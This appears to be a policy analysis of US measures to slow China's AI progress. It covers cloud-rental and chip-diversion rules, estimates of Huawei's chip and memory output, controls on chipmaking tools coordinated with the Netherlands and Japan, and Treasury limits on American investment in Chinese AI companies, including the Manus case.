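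Hiring more inspectors looks like the best value of the available options. Under the assumptions of the earlier H20 example, that ban was worth its cost only if a month of lead is worth at least $8 billion. At that value, spending another $191 million a year would need to lengthen the lead by less than a day to pay for itself. Inspectors can also act on evidence that is already public, such as a buyer's servers needing a large share of its country's data-centre power. But more money won't help much if officials don't act on what investigators find. Trump repeatedly approved action against suspected diverters, but his approvals had led to nothing by 11 November.

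The chip-tracking bill in the annual defence package may make some of this compulsory. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access itself, so it could cover chips inside the United States. Patel and colleagues say the House has passed it, but it is not part of the defence package.

### Objections and replies

Cloud companies object mainly to the cost and uncertainty. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list, and banks have paused loans for some projects. The rule does not ban these deals, shipments or loans outright, so some of the disruption may fade once BIS starts to issue licences.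 One would also expect this disruption if much of the region's demand was Chinese.

SemiAnalysis also argues that the US gains strategically when Chinese developers rent chips abroad. American companies earn the profits, China has slightly less reason to develop its own chips, and the US government can watch what Chinese customers do and cut them off at any time.

The best of these arguments is that Washington can stop a rental within days but can't recall an H200 that has reached Shanghai. By that reasoning, it makes little sense to let Chinese companies own almost 900,000 chips while making it harder for them to rent chips abroad. The November rule may increase demand for the licensed chips, since SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models overseas. Washington could get most of the benefit of both policies by approving some rentals and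 fewer sales.

The monitoring argument is weaker because it assumes that cloud companies tell the government what their Chinese customers are doing. Apparently, they don't even report how much computing power those customers use. Licences could fix this if BIS made regular reporting a condition of approval.

Host governments have a fair complaint about unequal treatment. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without the new country licence, but a Malaysian company can't. The stakes are high in Malaysia, where SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in January 2025. The argument for the distinction is that American owners are easier to punish, and that several of the largest alleged smuggling cases ran through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The public evidence about Brazil is much thinner. BIS could answer much of the complaint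 by exempting local companies that accept inspections and location checks, instead of judging trustworthiness by the owner's nationality.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Trade statistics should give the earliest warning. If China keeps importing servers worth around $400,000 each through Malaysia and Indonesia, diversion is continuing. If expensive servers start arriving in countries with too little electricity to run them, smugglers have probably moved their routes there.

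Black-market prices can also help show whether more chips are getting in, though they are harder to interpret. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the Chinese black market in early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If that price fell while Chinese developers still complained of shortages, it would suggest that more chips were getting in. But it could also mean that buyers had switched to licensed H200s or Huawei chips, so the price is informative only alongside sales figures for those chips.

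By 17 February, operators that rent a million H100-equivalents to Chinese companies should have applied for licences or dropped many of those customers. If few apply and Chinese developers report no disruption, those developers have probably moved to American data centres, hidden behind intermediaries or relabelled their work as recommender systems. Nvidia's own policy would not prevent this, because it only requires cloud partners abroad to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. A partner with 100,000 H200s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the threshold.

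## Controls on chipmaking tools and China's own chip production

Huawei will make AI chips this year with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H200s, almost as much as all the American chips BIS had approved for China by May. Washington restricts chipmaking tools and memory to keep Chinese production from growing much faster.

Many analysts think these restrictions matter more in the long run than limits on chips. An imported chip adds to China's compute once and is outdated within a few years, but a machine can make chips for a decade or more. Tools are also harder to smuggle, since the largest weigh over 100 tonnes and need their maker's engineers to install them. The argument is weaker if the next two years prove decisive. Turning a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip takes about eight months, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion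 in AI chip revenue this year*. A factory also needs months to install and tune a new machine, so a tool that reaches China today will add few AI chips before 2028.

### Where China depends on foreign suppliers

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML has never shipped China an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the kind that prints the finest patterns. Chinese factories use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength about 14 times longer. The best of these, immersion machines, focus the light through a film of water.

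SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes finer patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each extra pass takes time and can go wrong, which probably lowers SMIC's yield (the share of chips that work), according to the research firm TrendForce (2025). The extra passes also require more use of the tools that deposit thin films on the wafer, etch the pattern into them, and inspect for defects.

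| Step | Main foreign suppliers | What Washington and its allies block | What China can still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | All machines | None |
| DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | The newest immersion machines | Older immersion machines for less advanced factories, and servicing |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Certain advanced tools, and American tools for advanced factories | Tools for older types of chip |
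| Inspection | KLA, Hitachi, ASML | American tools for advanced factories, and some Dutch ones | Tools for older types of chip |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold separately | Memory already built into a licensed chip, such as the H200 |

Since October 2022, US rules have required American companies to get a licence before supplying or servicing a Chinese factory that makes advanced processors or memory, but they can usually supply one that makes older chips. SMIC makes both. Its total capacity is about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), which equals about 500,000 of the larger wafers that advanced factories use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that only about 60,000 of those are for advanced chips.

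Roughly seven-eighths of SMIC's capacity is for older chips that Washington mostly does not restrict. Lawmakers worry that Chinese companies buy tools for these older factories and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The risk is greatest with immersion lithography machines, because the same machine can make old chips with one exposure per layer and 7-nanometre-class chips with several.

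### Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips this year, and The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. An Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, compared with 15,800 for the H200, so it counts as 0.51 of an H200. Epoch AI's total implies that the older 910C counts as about 0.79.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H200-equivalents |
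|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

The top of Epoch AI's range is about 6% of Nvidia's output, or at most 1.4 million H200-equivalents. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, or single pieces of silicon, in 2026. Each Huawei chip of this type contains two dies, so that would make only 800,000 chips, or 400,000 to 630,000 H200-equivalents. Cambricon, the most prominent of the other Chinese designers, is targeting 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If each had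 half the power of an H200, they would add 250,000 H200-equivalents to Huawei's total.

All these conversions flatter Huawei somewhat, because its software makes poorer use of the hardware than Nvidia's does.

### From wafers to working chips

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the calculation below assumes 40% for the Ascend 950:

1. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 of the chip's dies, which measure roughly 400 square millimetres each. This allows for the incomplete ones at the wafer's round edge.
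2. At a 40% yield, 57 of the dies work.
3. Each chip needs two dies, so the wafer provides 28 chips if the packaging step ruins none.
4. At 0.51 H200s per chip, that is about 14 H200-equivalents per wafer.

At that rate, this year's 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 3,100 wafers a month. A 20% yield would double that number, and a 60% yield would cut it to 2,100. Even the highest figure is only about a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity.

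By the same arithmetic, a single immersion machine can make a large difference. Suppose it exposes 250 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time, and must expose each wafer 40 times. It can then handle about 3,600 wafers a month, enough for some 600,000 H200-equivalents a year. That is about two-thirds of the number of chips BIS approved, and the machine could support that output every year. SMIC would still need all the other tools and, above all, the memory.

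Analysts disagree about whether memory or processors limit Huawei more. Epoch AI points to memory, while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity the more immediate problem. Phones use some of that capacity. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026), and at a 50% yield those processors would take roughly 10,000 wafers a month. That still leaves far more capacity than Huawei's AI chips need, so memory looks like the tighter limit for Huawei unless SemiAnalysis' capacity figure is much too high. A smaller designer with less claim on SMIC's capacity may well find processors harder to get.

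### Memory and the forecast for 2027

BIS did not restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China until December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 million to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year.

The restrictions now seem to have a large effect. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were plentiful and SMIC used a third of its advanced wafers for Huawei's AI chips, Huawei could make about 6.8 million Ascend 950s a year. That would add 2.9 million H200-equivalents to the roughly 3 million that China now owns or rents, and would shorten its lag behind the United States by about six months if American compute grows fourfold a year. But HBM is scarce everywhere, and Huawei would have to outbid Nvidia for it. Even half the extra chips would shorten the lag by more than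 three months, about as much as delivering every American chip that BIS has approved.

Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but from a very low base. SemiAnalysis expects ChangXin Memory Technologies, the largest, to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Chips finished in 2027 will use memory from wafers started about five months earlier. If production grows steadily, there will be about 3.6 times as many of these wafers as there were for chips finished in 2026. Allowing for Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei's share will slip from 75% to 70%, Chinese HBM could support about 400,000 H200-equivalents in 2027, up from 120,000.

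Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would bring the total to about 800,000, slightly less than this year. The total depends on what Huawei builds. It plans to launch the Ascend 960DT early in 2027 and the 960PR in the third quarter (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). If the new chips carry more memory relative to their processing power, the total will be lower. Smuggled memory or better yields would raise it. Anything from 500,000 to 1.3 million seems plausible. SMIC expects the supply of AI chips to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

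Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make around 1 million H200-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it could make 12 million to 18 million in 2030. That increase would depend on Chinese memory factories getting enough tools, so sales of memory equipment deserve as much attention as equipment sales to SMIC.

### Chips made abroad for Chinese designers

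A Chinese designer can avoid SMIC's limits if a foreign factory makes its chips. Huawei did this on a large scale, stockpiling more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. At two dies per 910C, the stockpile is enough for about 1.1 million H200-equivalents, more than Huawei will make this year from all sources.

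TSMC's difficulty was that a factory sees a design and a customer's name but can't easily tell who will use the chip. Factories used to rely on what customers told them, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It now presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip for data centres unless one of three things is true:

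- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer has temporary authorised status.
- The factory packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that it has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The basic limit is 30 billion, and an H100 has 80 billion.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same thing.

The November 2026 rule leaves fewer of these options to designers that are based, or whose parent company is based, in countries where AI chips need a licence. These countries include China and now Singapore and Malaysia. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says the change greatly reduces the use of approved packaging companies and is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies. A Chinese-owned designer registered in Singapore will find it much harder to get a chip through without BIS examining its parent company.

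The rule will also burden honest designers in those countries, and South Korean chip factories and packaging companies expect to lose business. But Huawei's 2.9 million dies are a strong reason to accept that burden, because a front company only has to deceive a factory once to get enough chips for years of work.

Designers in Taiwan and most allied countries face easier requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that they can count as authorised if they have no Chinese parent and agree to submit information about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) has given them until 31 December to apply for full approval. A front company could try to register in one of these countries instead, so the controls depend heavily on how well BIS checks who owns the applicants.

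### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls have given China the motive and the customers to build its own chip industry. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and China now accounts for over 90% of its revenue, according to Ma (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Ma also cites observers who say the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

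Beijing was trying to build up domestic chip production long before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 it set a target of making 70% of core components and materials in China by 2025. The table compares the years before and after the controls. The equipment figures come from SEMI, the industry association, and the growth figures for the toolmaker Naura come from its annual reports.

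| Measure | Before the controls | After |
|---|---|---|
| New money for the national chip fund | 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| China's spending on chipmaking tools | $28 billion in 2022 | $50 billion in 2024 |
| Naura's revenue growth | 49% in 2020, 60% in 2021 | 50% in 2023, 35% in 2024 |
| SMIC's most advanced process | 14-nanometre in 2019, 7-nanometre class in 2022 | Still 7-nanometre class in 2026 |
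| Huawei's best AI chip | About 80% as fast as Nvidia's best in 2020 | About 15% as fast in 2026 |

The chip fund grew by 47% between its first and second rounds and by 69% between its second and third, so spending rose somewhat faster after the controls. Tool purchases jumped much more, but foreign companies made most of those tools, so the jump is better evidence that Chinese factories stockpiled before the rules could tighten again than that they became self-sufficient.

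Naura's growth did not speed up. But a company usually finds it harder to grow by 50% a year as it gets bigger, so the controls may have kept its growth from slowing. They could plausibly have done so by stopping advanced factories from buying the best American tools. A factory that can buy those tools has little reason to risk an expensive production line on a Chinese one, and Chinese toolmakers need their tools to be used in production in order to improve them.

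Epoch AI suggests that Huawei's software could improve in a similar way as more Chinese developers have to use it. But when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, it failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

China's chips have fallen further behind. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports from a teardown that SMIC's newest process fits more transistors into the same area than its predecessor, but that a large efficiency gap remains. The new process has about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade. The comparison of Huawei with Nvidia is inexact because it uses 16-bit speeds for 2020 and 4-bit speeds for 2026. The 2020 restrictions that cut Huawei off from TSMC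 also caused part of the decline. But if the controls had mainly sped up China's progress, its chips should have gained on Nvidia's by now.

The critics' best evidence may be still to come. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to have much effect until after 2030. If they work well then, Washington will have lost its most effective control and ASML will have a new competitor. By then, the controls will have held back Chinese chip production for about a decade.

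Overall, the controls have probably helped Chinese toolmakers and hurt Chinese AI chipmakers. That suggests concentrating on lithography, HBM and the tools to make HBM, which China can't replace soon. Even the Global Times' experts name advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck. Bans on ordinary etching and deposition tools look less worthwhile, since Naura and its competitor AMEC already sell substitutes and gain customers from a ban.

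### The Netherlands and Japan

The United States has no major lithography company, so it can't enforce the most important tool control alone. It could stop American sales of etching and deposition tools, but Japan's Tokyo Electron would take many of those sales. Japan and the Netherlands have partly matched US controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of tool in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for advanced immersion lithography machines that September, then extended the requirement to two older models a year later and to some inspection tools in 2025.

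Their rules mostly list particular machines, while American rules also restrict particular factories and buyers. A Japanese company can therefore sell SMIC some tools that an American competitor can't. The most important difference is in servicing. Both countries let their companies service machines in Chinese factories even when they would no longer allow the sale of those machines, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

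A ban on servicing the machines SMIC already owns would probably be the fastest-acting tool control available. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and spare parts, and yields suffer without them. The ban would therefore reduce output from existing machines, whereas a ban on new machines slows growth in later years. Chinese engineers would learn to do some of the servicing themselves, so the effect would be strongest in the first year or two.

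The MATCH Act, the chipmaking tools bill in the annual defence package, would press both allies to align. It would ban sales of immersion machines to anyone in China and restrict the Chinese companies SMIC, Huawei, ChangXin, Hua Hong and Yangtze Memory by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The bill's findings say that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components (U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026)).

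As introduced, the bill gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. After that, BIS would have to apply US export law to any allied chipmaking tool built with American technology. ASML would find this hard to avoid, because its San Diego subsidiary makes the light sources for its machines. When BIS widened the tool controls in December 2024, it chose not to use this power and exempted Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

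The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence package on 8 December. If the act becomes law this month with the 150-day deadline intact, the deadline will fall in May 2027.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, or 15–21% of its 2025 revenue, but thinks ASML could replace most of them with sales to other customers. The financial cost therefore looks manageable while chipmakers everywhere want more machines.

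The larger risk is to future cooperation. If Washington overrides the Dutch government on sales it has chosen to allow, ASML and Tokyo Electron will have a reason to replace American parts, just as Chinese companies have replaced American tools. An agreement limited to immersion machines and servicing would avoid most of that risk and still cover the equipment China finds hardest to replace. Jetten says he wants "a common solution", and the threat of the bill gives him a strong reason to offer one.

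## Limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies

Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury has banned Americans from investing in some Chinese AI and chip companies and required them to report investments in others. In October 2026 it proposed to ban investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, however small. The ban would make the investment limits the broadest US restrictions on Chinese AI, though probably not the most effective.

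China has plenty of its own cash, so the limits mainly target the advice, contacts and reputation that come with American money, which the Treasury Department calls "intangible benefits". According to *US Treasury Dept Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, a note on the 2024 draft by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Treasury exempted the kinds of deal that don't usually bring such benefits. For example, someone who buys a few listed shares through a broker doesn't advise the company's managers. The note adds that the Treasury doesn't review deals case by case. Investors therefore have to work out for themselves whether a deal is legal, whereas exporters apply to BIS for a licence.

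### The rules in force

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised in the United States, and to anyone in the country. American companies must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making banned investments. The rules mainly cover purchases of shares in private companies, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures, and some stakes in foreign funds that invest in China.

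Under the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, whether an American investment in a Chinese company is legal depends on what the company does. For AI, the rule's tests cover the system's intended use and the number of computing operations needed to train it.

| What the Chinese company develops | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Stay out |
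| Any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Stay out |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences | Stay out |
| Any other AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report the deal |
| AI for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Report the deal |
| Any other AI system | Nothing |

The rules also ban investment in most Chinese quantum computing and in Chinese makers of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and chip design software. Investors must report deals with other Chinese chip companies. A deal that would otherwise only need a report is illegal if the company is on the Entity List.

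Investors have until 30 days after a deal closes to report it, so the Treasury usually finds out too late to prevent it. Venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals submitted only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or about 57 a year.

In July 2026, the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it, according to ABC News. The fine was more than twice the investment, so other small investors will probably notice it. Large funds have more to fear from the maximum penalty, which is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum of over $370,000, whichever is greater.

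Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the programme, but the Treasury asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). That may be enough to read one notification a week, but it seems low for finding investors who don't report, especially if many more deals become illegal.

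### The October 2026 proposal

The COINS Act of December 2025 added two sectors, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and five countries: Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Venezuela doesn't meet the draft's conditions today, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026). The Act left most of the technical detail to the Treasury, including how far the new sectors would extend, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The Treasury then used its power under the Act to add biotechnology.

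The changes for AI and chips go well beyond what the Act required. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), from a research firm that follows China's economy, calls the new bans "uncharacteristically broad" for this administration. The main ones are:

- AI: the compute thresholds and most of the tests of use disappear. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, and the definition includes agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.
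- Chips: the ban extends to high-bandwidth memory, inputs for deep-ultraviolet lithography and the optical parts that link chips in data centres. Investors would have to report deals with makers of any other chip and of less advanced chipmaking tools.
- Chinese control: a company counts as Chinese if a Chinese citizen, company or government body can direct its management, whether by owning shares, by contract or in some other way. It also counts if its main business activities are in China, wherever it has its official headquarters.
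- Executives: Americans who run foreign companies must personally tell the Treasury about any reportable deal that they knowingly direct. At present they only have to stay out of decisions on deals that would be illegal for an American company.
- The 1260H list: a reportable deal becomes illegal if the target or one of its affiliates is on this Pentagon list of companies that it says work with China's military.

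The 1260H trigger doesn't ban any additional AI deals, because every AI deal it could cover would already be illegal, but it does ban some chip deals. An American fund could still invest in an ordinary chip-testing company if it reported the deal, but not if the company belonged to Tencent, which the Pentagon added to the 1260H list in January 2025.

The extension to memory looks like the best-targeted part of the proposal. High-bandwidth memory is probably the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Chinese memory makers are still learning to produce it in large quantities and could benefit from the advice of people who have done so elsewhere.

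Accounts differ on what the proposal's $50,000 exception covers. ABC News describes the whole rule as applying only above that amount. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) describes the exception as lifting only the duty to report, so a banned investment would remain illegal at any size. Radar Digital's account is more specific and fits the Treasury's reasoning better, since a famous investor's name can help a startup even if the investment is small. If it is right, the exception is nearly useless for AI, because every AI deal would be illegal and there would be no legal small deals to report.

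*Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, confirms that the current rules apply for now and that the proposal is not retroactive, which should reassure existing investors somewhat. Comments were due by 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The final rule will set the date it takes effect.

### A worked example

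Suppose an American venture firm wants to invest $5 million in a private company in Hangzhou that sells accounting software. The company has trained a model with 1 billion parameters to read invoices, using 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²²

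That is about an eighth of the reporting threshold, and reading invoices isn't one of the listed uses, so under the current rules the investor can go ahead without telling anyone. Under the proposal the deal would be illegal, because the company develops an AI system. The size of the model wouldn't matter, and neither would the amount invested if the narrower account of the $50,000 exception is correct.

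Changing the company's model shows how much of the current system the proposal would remove.

| Chinese company | Training operations | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting company, 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | No duty | Ban |
| Same company, 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²³ | Report | Ban |
| Maker of warehouse robots with a small model | 10²² | Report | Ban |
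| DeepSeek, with V3 as its largest model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Report | Ban |
| Developer of a model three times as expensive to train as V3 | 10²⁵ or slightly less | Report | Ban |
| Developer of a model ten times as expensive to train as V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Ban | Ban |

The DeepSeek row shows the problem with the old thresholds. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training took about a third of the operations needed to trigger the ban. DeepSeek had no outside venture investors at the time. If it had wanted them, an American firm could have invested in the company that most alarmed Washington in early 2025 and reported the deal a month later, unless one of the tests of use applied.

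The Treasury could have lowered the threshold, but better training methods would soon have made the new one obsolete too. Rhodium Group attributes the flat ban to this problem. A flat ban is also easier to apply, because an investor can usually tell whether a software company develops AI, but the number of operations used to train each model may be secret.

### How much American money there was

*U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong (2023) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the best study of the subject. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals from 2015 to 2021, or 17% of all investment deals in the sector. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money invested in the sector. The dollar figure overstates the American contribution because it includes money from Chinese and other investors in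 the same deals. About 90% of the American deals were at the venture stage, when investors' advice and introductions are most valuable.

These figures offer some support for the idea that American investors bring more than money. The average deal with an American participant raised about $100 million, compared with $37 million for the others. American backing may have attracted the extra money. But American firms probably also chose companies that were already doing well, and they had little reason to join tiny local deals. The averages therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to American investors.

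American venture investment in China then fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, across all industries, according to PitchBook data that Reuters reported in August 2023. The fall was mostly unrelated to the rules, since President Biden did not sign his order until 9 August 2023 and the rules took effect almost a year and a half later.

The worldwide slump in venture investment accounts for roughly half of the $23.2 billion fall in American investment in China in 2022. Venture investment worldwide fell by 35% that year, according to the data company Crunchbase, as interest rates rose and technology shares dropped. At the same rate, American investment in China would have fallen to $21.4 billion. The other half of the fall was specific to China. Beijing had cracked down on its internet companies, stopped Ant Group's share sale and punished the ride-hailing company DiDi for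 listing in New York, and lockdowns hurt the economy in 2022. Some American investors may also have expected restrictions, since Congress had been debating them for over a year.

The political pressure had clearer effects in 2023. Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful American investors in Chinese technology, announced in June that it would separate from its Chinese arm, and GGV Capital announced a similar split in September. Their Chinese teams continued under new names, and investment rules cannot remove the experience those teams gained over years as part of American firms.

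Some American money still goes into Chinese AI companies. The Treasury's 57 notifications a year match the annual average of 57 deals that Weinstein and Luong found at the height of the boom. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the notifications include chip companies and leave out AI deals too minor to report. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the current rules have driven American investors out, or that the proposal would have no investment left to stop.

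### Can China replace the money?

The semiconductor industry's main complaint in 2024 was that the United States was acting alone. Its American trade association told the Treasury it was increasingly concerned about the "unilateral nature" of the rule (SIA 2024). If an American fund withdraws from a deal, a Gulf or European one can take its place. According to Skadden, the European Union has only begun to consider its own programme. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press trading partners to copy its rules, because otherwise European companies could make deals that American ones can't.

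American investment has some value to Chinese developers. China's low spending on AI explains more of its lag than the effect of export controls on prices, and the shortage of money affects startups most. So the Treasury may be too quick to concede that money doesn't matter.

Suppose that limits keep American investors from giving Chinese developers $2 billion in one year, all of which would have gone to compute. Suppose also that China spends $50 billion a year on AI, since Alibaba alone plans to spend about $18 billion. The extra money would have raised the total by 4%. If American compute grows fourfold each year, that would have shortened China's lag by 12 × ln(1.04) ÷ ln(4), or about a third of a month. If a month of lead is worth $8 billion, the break-even value in the H20 example, keeping the money out is worth about $2.7 billion.

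The cost to Americans is much smaller than $2 billion, because the investors can put their money into something else. If the Chinese investments would have earned $400 million more than the alternatives, the ban would be worth its cost unless other investors replaced more than about 85% of the missing money. They might well replace that much for a company as prominent as Moonshot, but probably not for a young startup with an unproven idea.

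These effects are small compared with those of the other measures. Under the same growth assumption, delivering every American chip that BIS has approved would shorten China's lag by six to ten times as much.

### Public shares

Americans can buy publicly traded shares in many of the Chinese companies they may not invest in privately. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so an American venture firm may not buy new shares from it privately. In January 2026, Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by listing in Hong Kong, where Americans can now buy their shares.

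According to McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*, the exception doesn't cover investments that give an American more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. A fund can't use it to get a seat on the board. The Treasury keeps a separate list of Chinese companies with military or surveillance ties whose shares Americans can't buy, including SMIC and the facial-recognition company SenseTime.

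The exception for listed shares makes sense if advice and contacts are the main concern. When an American buys Z.ai shares from another shareholder, Z.ai gets neither advice nor cash. But demand from American funds raises the share price, which lets the company raise more money for each new share it issues. A higher price also lets early investors sell at a profit and fund new startups. A rule meant to deny China capital would have to cover listed shares, which would affect millions of American savers through index funds.

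Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* describes a similar compromise for investors who put money into a fund without managing it. The current rules exempt their commitments of up to $2 million, and the COINS Act lets the Treasury set a new limit.

### Manus

The clearest test of the current rules came in April 2025, within months of their taking effect, when the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the startup behind Manus. The investment valued the startup, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, at about $500 million. It had launched Manus in March as an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a market or building a website.

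In May 2025, Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark about its investment in the AI startup Manus. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the outbound investment rules didn't apply. Manus ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba instead of training its own large model, and its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands. That summer, Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of its staff in China. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move.

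In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January, and in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

Under the proposed rule, neither of the lawyers' arguments would work. Agent software would count as an AI system no matter whose model it runs on, and the company's main activities were in China when Benchmark invested. The new test of control would also treat a company as Chinese, even if it is in Singapore, when a Chinese founder can direct its management.

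That last change, a test based on the founder's citizenship, could be a mistake because it treats American investment that draws companies out of China the same as investment that builds them up there. Manus left China within months of receiving American money and then agreed to sell itself to an American company. If the sale had gone through, the United States would have gained a team of engineers and a popular product. Beijing evidently thought so too, since it otherwise had little reason to stop the sale.

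The current rules exempt an American investor that buys out all of a company's Chinese owners, as long as the company is no longer Chinese afterwards. The Treasury could extend this exemption to earlier investments, for instance in companies that have moved their staff, data and intellectual property out of China and kept them out for a year. Some companies might move only on paper, so inspectors could check payrolls and office leases, which are harder to fake than a registered address.

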